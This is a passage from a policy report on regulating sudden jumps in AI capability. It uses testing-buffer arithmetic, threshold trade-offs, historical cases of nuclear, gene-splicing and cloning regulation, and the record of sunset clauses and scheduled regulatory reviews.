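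Maskin and Tirole objected that a sufficiently clever contract could make such control unnecessary. In their scheme, the mine's manager would state the cost of the coal, the plant could challenge the figure, and heavy fines would give both a reason to be honest. Hart replied that no such contract had been found 18 years after they published the idea, and concluded that people are not fully rational. The objection is weaker still for AI, because the scheme relies on both sides knowing the true cost afterwards, and a regulator often will not know what the company knows.

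### How much time a safety buffer buys

Someone with the power to respond also needs time to use it. Suppose the warning level sits 7 units below the dangerous level, capability rises 1 unit a month, tests take place every 4 months, and safeguards take 3 months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test. This is discovered at the next test, 4 months later, and the safeguards are ready 3 months after that, just as the model reaches the dangerous level.

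In general, the worst-case exposure in months is

T + S − B/v,

or zero if that is negative, where T is the interval between tests, S the time needed for safeguards, B the buffer and v the monthly speed of progress. If speed doubles, danger arrives after 3.5 months and the public is exposed for another 3.5. A level jump of 7 units from just below the warning level brings the danger at once, and leaves up to 7 months exposed.

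This result changes if the law sets a gate that bars anyone from using a new model until it has passed its tests and any safeguards it needs are ready. The gate delays use of the model during the months when people would otherwise have been exposed to its risks.

| | Dangerous level reached | Safeguards ready, at worst | Exposure without a gate | Delay with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a month | Month 7 | Month 7 | None | None |
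| 2 units a month | Month 3.5 | Month 7 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Jump of 7 units | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months | 7 months |

More frequent testing removes a much larger share of the exposure from a rate change than from a level jump. With monthly tests, exposure falls from 3.5 months to half a month when progress doubles in speed, but only from 7 months to 4 after a jump. Even continuous testing would leave 3 months of exposure after a jump, because safeguards take that long to build. Only a gate, or safeguards built in advance, can remove that remaining exposure.

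Because the gate relies on tests, a model with a capability nobody forecast can pass unless someone has the right to hold it on suspicion alone. The gate also covers only release, not use inside the company. While release is delayed, staff can work with the model, a thief can steal it, and the company can use it to build a stronger one. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this danger because it assumes that internal AI models create no risk until deployment.

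The 3 months for safeguards is also an assumption, since nobody has measured the real figure. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't catch up. Full-speed development would take 18 months, so the deadline is 30 months. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as risky as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. This would take a little over 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, with all computing power devoted to safety. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

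Gan's main policy puts all computing power into safety first and then repeats the original development path. The late start is less of a drawback than it seems, because computing power keeps growing. If it quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can follow the old path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy meets both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. A sounder lesson is that a pause cannot undo a breach that happened before it began.

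### False alarms and missed ones

A regulator could widen the safety buffer to 14 units, enough for progress at double speed. But the warning would then come much earlier and stop more models that were never going to be dangerous.

Suppose 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous. A low threshold catches nine of them but also halts 30 of the 90 harmless ones. A high threshold catches six and halts five harmless ones. Counting each needless halt as 1, the totals are:

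| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless models halted | 30 | 5 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 | 35 | 25 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 50 | 85 |

The low threshold is better once a missed danger does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless halt. The regulator should halt a single model if the probability of danger exceeds H/(H + M), where H is the harm from a needless halt and M is the harm from a missed danger. That cutoff is one in six when a miss is five times as harmful as a needless halt, and one in 21 when it is 20 times as harmful.

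The balance also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one in 100 is dangerous and the tests are equally accurate, a miss must be about 92 times as harmful as a needless halt before the low threshold is better. Making needless halts less harmful has the opposite effect. If officials can lift a mistaken halt quickly and reduce its harm from 1 to 0.2, the low threshold is better even when the harm from a miss is only 5. Easy reversal therefore allows an earlier alarm as well as helping to correct errors.

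Theory can't establish how large the losses would be. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours, but AI has no comparable record of accidents, and Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of its risks highly unreliable. If missing a danger could mean catastrophe, that loss dominates the calculation, and a small change in a guessed probability can reverse whether binding in advance is better than deciding later. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends specifying such extreme outcomes and using scenarios to plan for them.

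Theory also cannot show that anyone will enforce the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume an infinite penalty for breaking their speed limit, and Gan assumes that the regulator commits to a rule, but real governments change. A 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that this oversight disappeared after a change of administration.

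## Historical cases: nuclear energy, gene splicing and cloning

Governments and scientists have had to regulate abrupt changes in technology, and there are good records of who acted and when in three cases. The United States had no law on nuclear energy when it revealed the atomic bomb in 1945, and Congress passed a very strict one within a year. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, before anyone was harmed, and later loosened their rules in stages. Britain already had an embryo law and a licensing authority when Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, exposed a gap in the law's definition of an embryo.

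### Nuclear energy, 1945 to 1954

The atomic bomb was a level jump equal to thousands of years of earlier progress in explosives, and most of the people who would have to regulate it learned of it when the public did. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how secrecy delayed planning for its control. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set out the problem of postwar control in April 1945, but officials gave it little serious thought until the bombing of Hiroshima that August. Even then, planners often did not know the facts about their own side. In one military plan from January 1946, they assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had about seven.

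The Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), published that March, was the most detailed early plan for international control. It is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the work. Its main drafters, a board of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, offered it as "a place to begin". They believed that inspectors alone could not stop a country from building bombs in secret, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. Countries could still run civilian power stations.

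The consultants tried to prepare for future discoveries. The new authority would do its own research, including on weapons. As a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would have a decisive advantage if the treaty collapsed.

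But the plan depended on the consultants' guess that they could "denature" civilian fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs and would be hard to remove. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it did not work. The report did call for "constant reconsideration of the dividing line" between safe and dangerous activities, which is roughly adaptive regulation. But moving that line would have been difficult once power stations in many countries held the fuel.

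President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 threatened violators with swift punishment and removed the great powers' right to veto it. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to give up anything, so the Americans could have collected the information and then withdrawn. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with all countries destroying their atomic weapons within three months and each punishing its own violators. When the UN voted that December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

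Baruch's critics said the fight over the veto was pointless at the time, since any country could go to war over a broken treaty with or without a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the diplomacy was poor but think better diplomacy would probably have failed too. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed a mortal danger to Moscow, and Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials saw little urgency because they expected the United States to remain the only nuclear power for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

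Narrower agreements came later, including test bans and limits on the spread of nuclear weapons (*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, 2022). Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that draws lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. The nuclear record fits this, but the partial measures came too late to prevent the arms race. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959.

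The American government moved faster at home. Truman wrote to Congress about atomic energy on 3 October 1945 (Truman Library, 1945) and signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (US Congress, 1946) the following August. The act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, the fuel of bombs and reactors, and of nearly every plant that could produce it. Congress conceded in the opening section that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian nuclear power, so any law on the subject would "necessarily be subject to revision".

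Several clauses put that admission into practice. The law defined fissionable material as plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the commission found capable of releasing substantial energy through a nuclear chain reaction. If physicists discovered a new bomb material, the commission could bring it under the law without going back to Congress.

Whenever the commission judged that a new civilian use of nuclear energy had become practical, it had to report to the president on the likely social, economic and international effects and recommend any new laws. The president then had to send the report to Congress, and the commission could issue no licence until Congress had been in session for 90 days, so legislators would have time to act on expert advice before the new use began. But another clause barred licences for almost any activity that produced fissionable material. Uranium-fuelled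 reactors make plutonium as they run, so the procedure was of little use for nuclear power stations, the most important civilian use.

Under a second trigger, the United States would share nothing about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Secrecy was the default, and after the Baruch Plan failed, Congress had no safeguards to recognise. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a history of the law, the bill initially focused strongly on research and openness, and gained harsh penalties for leaks late in its passage. Under the final version, someone who passed on secrets intending to harm the country could face execution.

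The law's strictness also rested on the assumption that only America had the bomb. Eisenhower, in a 1954 message quoted by the Department of Justice (1957), recalled that this was the case when Congress wrote the law. The monopoly ended in 1949, but the law's basic structure lasted another five years. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower attributed the change to eight years of technical progress. The American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace* quotes one of his examples, the nuclear submarine, whose practicality had seemed doubtful in 1946.

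Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, give more weight to rivalry. Forecasts of energy demand showed no immediate need for nuclear power stations, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build them first. If they are right, the promise to revise the law was not enough, and Congress acted when it saw that leaving the law alone would hurt American prestige.

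The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the US government's monopoly on technical data and let private companies build reactors, although the government kept ownership of their fuel. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission to promote the new industry, keep it safe, and continue making weapons. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties proved incompatible in a single agency and gradually damaged its credibility on safety.

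The new licensing system made that conflict worse. Because reactor designs were new and varied, the commission judged each one separately. It would let a company start building while safety questions remained open, provided they could probably be answered before the company loaded any fuel. This left room to learn, but by the time the answers came, the company had spent its money, so a refusal would be expensive. Kydland and Prescott described the same problem in their flood plain example. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an experimental type of reactor in Michigan, and the commission granted a building permit despite its expert advisers' reservations.

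### Gene splicing, 1974 to the early 1980s

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists join from different sources, for instance by putting an animal gene into a bacterium that copies it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed in 1973 that the method worked. No law covered it, and nobody knew whether a laboratory might accidentally make a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics.

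Russo describes the scientists' response as remarkably swift in *Reconsidering Asilomar*. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The pause would last "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and scientists had made some progress on the open questions.

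That condition is vague, and the letter named nobody to decide when researchers had met it. Scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, as Berg and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, and this meeting provided the missing deadline. The scientists agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

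The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required little more than ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required sealed cabinets and airlocks like those used for the deadliest germs. Researchers could add a second barrier, biological containment, by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The middle of its three levels required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to preserve the inserted DNA in ordinary conditions.

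A higher level on one scale could make up for a lower level on the other. An experiment that inserted random pieces of monkey or human DNA, for example, needed either P4 with the middle level of biological containment or P3 with the highest. Because the requirements came in steps, officials could relax the rules for one type of experiment while still controlling the rest. A single ban on "dangerous gene splicing" would have given them much less room to adjust.

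Compliance was fairly easy to secure at first because the field was small. Only a few laboratories had the skills, many of their leaders knew one another, and several had signed the letter. They also published their results, which made secret rule-breaking less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, by contrast, can gain a lead from months of hidden work. Besides persuading researchers, NIH could withdraw grants from universities that ignored the guidelines. Some researchers still failed to comply. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco destroyed DNA clones it had made using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified.

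NIH could enforce its guidelines at universities but not at private companies such as Genentech, which Boyer had helped to found in 1976. Members of Congress introduced several bills that would have bound everyone, but none became law. NIH instead invited companies to register their work. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in 1977 and made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including businesses.

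The race to make human insulin in bacteria exposed another weakness, because the containment rules depended partly on where the DNA came from. The strictest rules applied to DNA taken from human cells, and in 1978 a Harvard team travelled to a military laboratory in England for suitable facilities. Genentech and its partners wanted to make the same product but built the insulin genes from chemicals, so they faced much lighter requirements. Any indicator based on a particular method gives developers a reason to look for a different one.

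As evidence accumulated, NIH eased the rules. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Researchers who tried to infect mice with a cloned virus also found much less danger than people had feared. NIH published a major revision in December 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments with the standard strain were exempt. A permanent advisory committee recommended changes and the NIH director decided on them, so NIH could relax the guidelines without an act of Congress.

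This is close to what theory recommends when false alarms are likely, which is to act early and make the response easy to reverse. But the scientists who wanted lighter rules also supplied much of the expert advice, and the government added more outsiders to the committee in 1978. The feared disasters did not occur, so we can't tell whether the system would have kept its stricter rules if the evidence had been frightening and commercially inconvenient.

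### Cloning and British embryo law, 1990 to 2008

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence. A new public body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, decided who should have one. The Act defined an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", as quoted in ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, a law report on a later dispute. A separate clause, aimed at cloning, forbade scientists from replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, the part of the cell that holds most of its genes.

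The scientists who announced Dolly in February 1997 had replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised sheep's egg with one from an adult cell. The egg was never fertilised, and it was not an embryo when they replaced its nucleus. Anyone who used this technique with human eggs would therefore seem to escape both the definition and the ban. Parliament had foreseen cloning but had written the law around a different method.

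Ministers assumed that the Act covered cloned embryos anyway. The ProLife Alliance, a political party that opposed embryo research, challenged that view in 2001, hoping to expose the gap rather than legalise cloning. On 15 November the High Court ruled in its favour. The judge reasoned that without fertilisation there was no embryo under the Act, according to *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. Mayor reports in *UK Court of Appeal agrees CNR clones are embryos* that, as a result, people could legally carry out cloning by this technique.

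Parliament responded in 19 days. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law on 4 December 2001, made it a crime to place in a woman any human embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". This wording dealt better with surprises than the 1990 definition had, because it covered every alternative to fertilisation, including techniques that nobody had invented. The Act passed quickly partly because it was very short and dealt with one thing that almost nobody in Parliament wanted to allow.

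It did nothing about cloned embryos that stayed in the laboratory. *Cell phoney*, a journal article on the case, explains that if the technique fell outside the 1990 Act, nobody would regulate the creation of such embryos or their use in research. The licensing authority had staff, expertise and a procedure for assessing research, but it could not extend its own legal powers and had to wait for the courts or Parliament.

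The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 18 January 2002, just over two months after the High Court's decision, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed the result in March 2003. E-law Resources' *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* quotes Lord Bingham's principle that a court should give effect to Parliament's purpose. Bingham reasoned that Parliament had wanted to control the creation of live human embryos outside the body and could not have meant to exclude a type it did not know was possible. The phrase about fertilisation only fixed when protection began. According to *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Steyn added that courts should generally treat an Act as "always speaking", and so apply it to present-day conditions.

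The Lords read the specific ban more narrowly because it referred to a cell of an embryo, and an unfertilised egg was not such a cell. The authority could therefore license research on cloned embryos, and it granted the first licence in 2004.

Bruno Quintavalle, who led the ProLife Alliance, objected in *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* that Parliament had clearly intended to ban all human cloning. Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* replies that Parliament wanted to prevent the birth of cloned babies but had allowed scientists to create embryos for research, and so would probably have accepted cloned ones. Each side is guessing what legislators would have decided about something they had not considered. LawAI's advice to interpret the EU's AI law by its purpose faces the same difficulty. A law's purpose can extend it to an unforeseen development, but may leave open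 whether the regulator should forbid or license it.

The authority was much more useful when its legal power was clear. In a later case about testing embryos to find a tissue match for a sick child, the Lords accepted that the authority could judge the new technique. Progress Educational Trust's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* explains that, in the Lords' view, Parliament had created a regulator to make informed and fairly quick decisions as medicine advanced.

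In 2008 Parliament amended the definition of an embryo to include an egg undergoing any process capable of producing one, and gave ministers the power to extend the definition in response to scientific developments. Congress had given the Atomic Energy Commission a similar power over new bomb materials in 1946. The ministers' power would have helped in November 2001, when the regulator could see the gap but neither it nor ministers could close it without a court or a new Act.

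### What the comparison can support

The dates show how much depends on what the authorities were trying to do.

| | Nuclear energy | Gene splicing | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump became public | August 1945 | 1973 | February 1997 |
| First restriction prompted by the jump | August 1946, by law | July 1974, voluntary | December 2001, by law |
| General rules in place | August 1946 | June 1976 | Already, since 1990 |
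| First major rewrite | August 1954 | December 1978 | 2008 |
| Who could cover a new case | The commission for materials, Congress for most uses | NIH, for those it funded | The courts and Parliament |

In all three cases, people could restrict the technology quickly once they had both authority and broad agreement, neither of which the Baruch Plan had. Rules changed fastest for gene splicing, where an agency could revise its own guidelines, and much more slowly where legislators had to act. This supports letting a regulator update technical definitions and relax safeguards without a new statute. The cases give weaker support for letting the same body set policy on its own, since the Atomic Energy Commission had wide discretion and used some of it to help the industry it regulated.

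Three cases cannot prove any of this, however. People remember these episodes because they were dramatic, and they tend to overlook quiet updates that prevented problems. Choosing the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, instead of the Baruch Plan would also make international control look more promising. And each outcome had several causes. Gene splicing had a small community, flexible rules and a hazard that proved milder than feared, and without a comparable case missing only one of these, their effects cannot be separated.

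Zaidi and Dafoe raise the same problem about their own study, which they treat as a single observation. A different shock, such as Stalin dying in 1945, might have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying how people behaved at many points and relying less on the outcome. This approach suits questions about design. We can see that a licensing clause excluded power reactors, or that a definition based on fertilisation left a regulator unsure of its powers, without knowing whether international control could have worked.

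Some scholars think nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison for AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon. It has many uses, and private companies develop much of it. On this view, a plan to control one rare material or one kind of bomb offers governments little guidance on software that spreads through the whole economy.

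Zaidi, a historian, and Dafoe, a political scientist, accept many of these differences and add others. Governments can detect nuclear tests more easily than dangerous AI, and the bomb had already destroyed two cities when talks began, whereas there might be no such warning with AI. They also note that AI research was far more open than bomb-making. That contrast has weakened since 2021. For example, OpenAI's figures turned nine months before they were published. Zaidi and Dafoe defend the comparison on the grounds that great powers have rarely discussed giving up an advantage in a new technology, and that the officials of 1946 faced rivalry, secrecy and deep uncertainty about the science.

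The defence is stronger for how officials behave than for the tools they have. Negotiators over AI may well disagree about who must reveal information first, as the Americans and Soviets did. But one tool for controlling nuclear energy, government ownership of mines, depends on uranium having to be mined. The gene-splicing guidelines were effective because NIH could threaten to stop funding the research. Governments may lack that tool for AI, because private investors pay for most work on the leading models.

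## Records of laws that expire or must be reviewed

Congress acknowledged in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that the law would need revising, but it set no date and took eight years to revise it. A sunset clause or a scheduled review sets a date. American states have had sunset laws since 1976, and some agencies have worked under review deadlines for almost as long. Their records show how often legislators renewed a law out of habit, let one lapse by accident, or changed one because they had learned something.

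### What changes when expiry is the default

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one as the default, meaning whether the law continues if legislators do nothing. The default matters because passing a federal law in the United States normally requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. All three must therefore agree to end a permanent law or to keep a temporary one past its deadline. If each independently has a 90% chance of accepting a renewal in time, the temporary law has only about a 73% chance of surviving.

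A temporary law is usually easier to pass the first time, because its opponents know they will get another chance. They also have little reason to campaign for repeal in the second year of a three-year law when they can wait and block the renewal. But supporters have to win a second vote to renew the law. Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws clearly take less work overall, and that a sunset clause mainly moves the work to a later legislature.

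The argument for sunset clauses in laws on new technology is mostly about information. Legislators who vote again in three years will know more than they do today, and lobbyists who must come back for that vote have a reason not to mislead them. People also tend to overestimate a new risk just after a frightening event, and a temporary law lets politicians respond without committing the country to an overreaction. For these reasons, Gersen would make temporary laws the normal response to newly recognised risks.

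This advice has limits, some of which Gersen points out. If the first law was right, the second vote does little except give opponents a chance to end it. Legislators may also examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) disputes that sunset clauses tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility.

Gersen's main example shows how hard it can be to let a temporary law expire. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to drop cover for terrorism, and Congress spent about 15 months on a law under which the government would share their losses for three years. Insurers had already started to return to the market by the time it passed. Congress still extended the programme four times by the end of 2019, moving its expiry date to the end of 2027.

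### Closing state agencies on a schedule

A 1976 Colorado law was the first to set closure dates for state agencies. Legislative staff or auditors review each agency before its date and recommend whether to keep, change, merge or close it, and the agency closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, had already proposed to President Roosevelt that every agency should end within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it. Roosevelt found the proposal very funny and did not act on it.

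*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) reports that 36 states had passed some form of sunset law by 1982, but 12 of them had stopped using it by 1990. Reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few members of the public took part, and fewer agencies closed than supporters had expected. In 2002 McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active laws and at least 13 that had repealed, suspended or stopped using theirs. The U.S. Senate passed a general sunset bill by 87 votes to 1 in 1978, but Congress never enacted one.

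The best early figures come from Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the laws. Its report, *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), surveyed the officials who ran the reviews. States had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976, closing almost one in five, modifying one in three, and renewing the rest with little or no change. A typical review took 500 hours of staff time and cost nearly $12,000, and planning began on average 18 months before the agency was due to close. Officials in almost half the states said they lacked good information on how well agencies performed. In 70% of states, public hearings usually drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the officials said they heard only from the licensed professions the agency regulated.

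*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) collected 505 reviews from 11 states, most of them carried out between 2005 and 2014. The states ended 104 of the boards or laws they reviewed, or 21%. Ohio, which reviews large numbers of small boards and temporary committees, accounted for 79 of these closures. Without Ohio, the share falls to 11%. Closing a board can also leave regulation in place. When Maryland abolished its board of electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, it moved their regulation to a committee of the state nursing board.

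It's harder to tell whether the reviews saved money. The Texas commission that conducts them estimated that its reviews saved $720 million between 1982 and 2001, or $42.50 for every dollar spent, but it was assessing its own work and had narrowly survived an attempt to abolish it in 1993. Baugus and Bose quote a comparison by Jonathan Waller in which states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, though the difference could have been due to chance. Waller then isolated the effect of the laws in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (2009) and found that they lowered spending while services increased. He attributes the gain to legislators watching officials more closely rather than to agency closures.

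The Cicero Institute's *New Research*, a summary of a study covering 1963 to 2022, explains that earlier work mixed together laws that end agencies, laws that end rules, and reviews led by the executive. The Archbridge Institute, a think tank, found that laws aimed at agencies produced most of their gains in the first few rounds of review, as if states were clearing a backlog, and concluded that the threat of expiry has to be credible.

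If laws that expire or must be reviewed help mostly by clearing out old agencies and programmes, their record offers little reassurance about new technology, where a rule that was sensible two years ago may already be outdated. Their timetables are also very slow compared with the pace of AI. Colorado's legislature can create an agency for at most ten years and renew one for at most 15, according to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process*.

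The state laws also reduce regulation by default, because if legislators do nothing, the regulator is abolished and the business it supervised carries on. A legislature worried about AI could put the expiry date on a permission instead. For example, a company's licence to sell a powerful model might last a year, and the company would have to stop selling the model unless the licence was renewed.

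### Two federal laws, renewed and lapsed

The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks and gave American investigators much wider powers. Congress had doubts about some of these powers and set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005. At the deadline it extended them for a few months, and in March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two allowed investigators to wiretap a suspect across different phones and to demand business records. Congress set a new expiry date for these two, then extended them several times along with a related power from 2004.

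In 2011 Congress renewed all three powers until June 2015. Two years later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had used the business-records section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The 2015 deadline gave reformers leverage. Congress let the powers lapse briefly, then restored them in a law that ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 they lapsed again when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on further changes, although investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier.

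This record supports Gersen's claim that a deadline can help legislators correct a mistake, but most legislators and the public learned what the mistake was only from a leak, after the 2011 renewal had passed. A sunset clause guarantees a date for a decision, but someone still has to gather the evidence.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed despite broad support. It protected companies from certain lawsuits, including claims under competition law, when they shared warnings about hackers with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, noted that only months before the act expired on 30 September 2025, most people had expected it to be renewed.

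Congress restored the act on 12 November 2025, in the bill that reopened the government after a shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026, as Inside Privacy reported. Congress then let it lapse again. The next extension, signed on 3 February, lasted until 30 September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company deciding whether to share a warning in October 2025 could not have counted on that retroactive cover. A third stopgap moved the deadline to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. In late November, the act was still due to expire on that date.

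Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge, will support a long renewal only if it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House put a ten-year extension into its annual defence bill but the Senate did not. One well-placed legislator can therefore use the deadline to bargain over an issue that has little to do with how well the act works.

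Each short extension also creates another deadline that Congress can miss. The act has had four deadlines in less than 15 months, and Congress missed two of the first three. Even if the chance of missing any one deadline were 10%, the chance of missing at least one of four would be 34%.

The 35 business groups that campaigned for renewal in November 2026 argued that AI had nearly eliminated the delay between the discovery of a software weakness and its use in an attack. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI. In a report to Congress on 20 November, the Government Accountability Office, an official watchdog, found that the act's age makes it difficult to report threats specific to AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse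 Twice* (2026).

The act's expiry date should have been an ideal opportunity to update its definitions, but legislators have argued for more than a year about whether to renew it, which has left them little time to consider what it should cover. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share warnings about cyber threats, told Roll Call that legislators should renew the act unchanged for a medium term to give themselves time to update the definitions.

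The damage from the lapses may be small so far. Daniel had not seen much change in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. However, members of an established alliance are probably the least likely to stop sharing, and the longest gap lasted only six weeks. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the legal protections companies might share less, and that the government could again lack information about the threats it faced.

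The Patriot Act and the cyber law illustrate the two common ways sunset clauses fail. In routine renewal, legislators extend a law without the promised reconsideration because ending it looks risky. In accidental expiry, most legislators want the law but fail to renew it in time. Making renewal easier prevents accidental expiry but encourages routine renewal. A grace period partly resolves this conflict. In Colorado, an agency that is not renewed keeps working for a year while it winds up its affairs, so the legislature can still rescue it. Requiring an independent review before any vote would address routine renewal more directly, though the state records suggest that good reviews need more staff and data than many legislatures provide.

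### Rules with a promise to learn

Adaptive regulation keeps the existing rule in force during the review, so the rule cannot expire by accident. It usually fails because nobody carries out the review or nobody has gathered new information for it. McCray, Oye and Petersen examined 32 programmes in American environmental, health and safety regulation and found only five that avoided both failures. They described the work as an initial survey, so five in 32 is a poor estimate for regulation as a whole, but it suggests that such programmes are uncommon even in fields where regulators depend on science.

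In a 2019 paper, Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, two scholars of regulation, distinguished between unplanned and planned adaptation of rules. Adaptation is unplanned when an agency rewrites a rule because of a disaster or a lawsuit. Planned adaptation is discretionary when officials review the evidence on schedule and then decide what to do, and automatic when a formula written beforehand changes the rule. For example, a formula could raise or lower a fishing quota as the measured stock changes. Officials can overlook or postpone a discretionary revision, but they can also respond to something that a formula would leave out.

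Wiener's September 2026 paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, lists four features that make new technologies hard to regulate: little information at first, repeated change, the possibility of extreme outcomes, and people who react to the rules. Periodic review and updating address only the first two. For the other two, the paper recommends separate planning, which for reactions includes preparing to cope with harm as well as trying to prevent it. A large capability jump could fall into either of these last two categories, especially if companies respond to a rule by developing models in a way it doesn't cover. Wiener's support for adaptive regulation as the normal approach therefore doesn't imply that scheduled reviews can handle jumps on their own.

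### Air quality reviews that ran late

American air pollution limits are one of the clearest tests of mandatory review, because the law sets a deadline and requires expert advice. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality standards at least every five years and to consult an independent scientific committee. If a review shows that a limit no longer protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, the agency must change it.

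The reviews often ran late. The agency set its first limit on airborne particles in 1971 and completed reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, always more than five years apart. It finished the 1997 review on a court-ordered timetable after the American Lung Association sued. The limit on lead stayed the same for 30 years until 2008, when the agency, again under a court deadline, made it ten times stricter.

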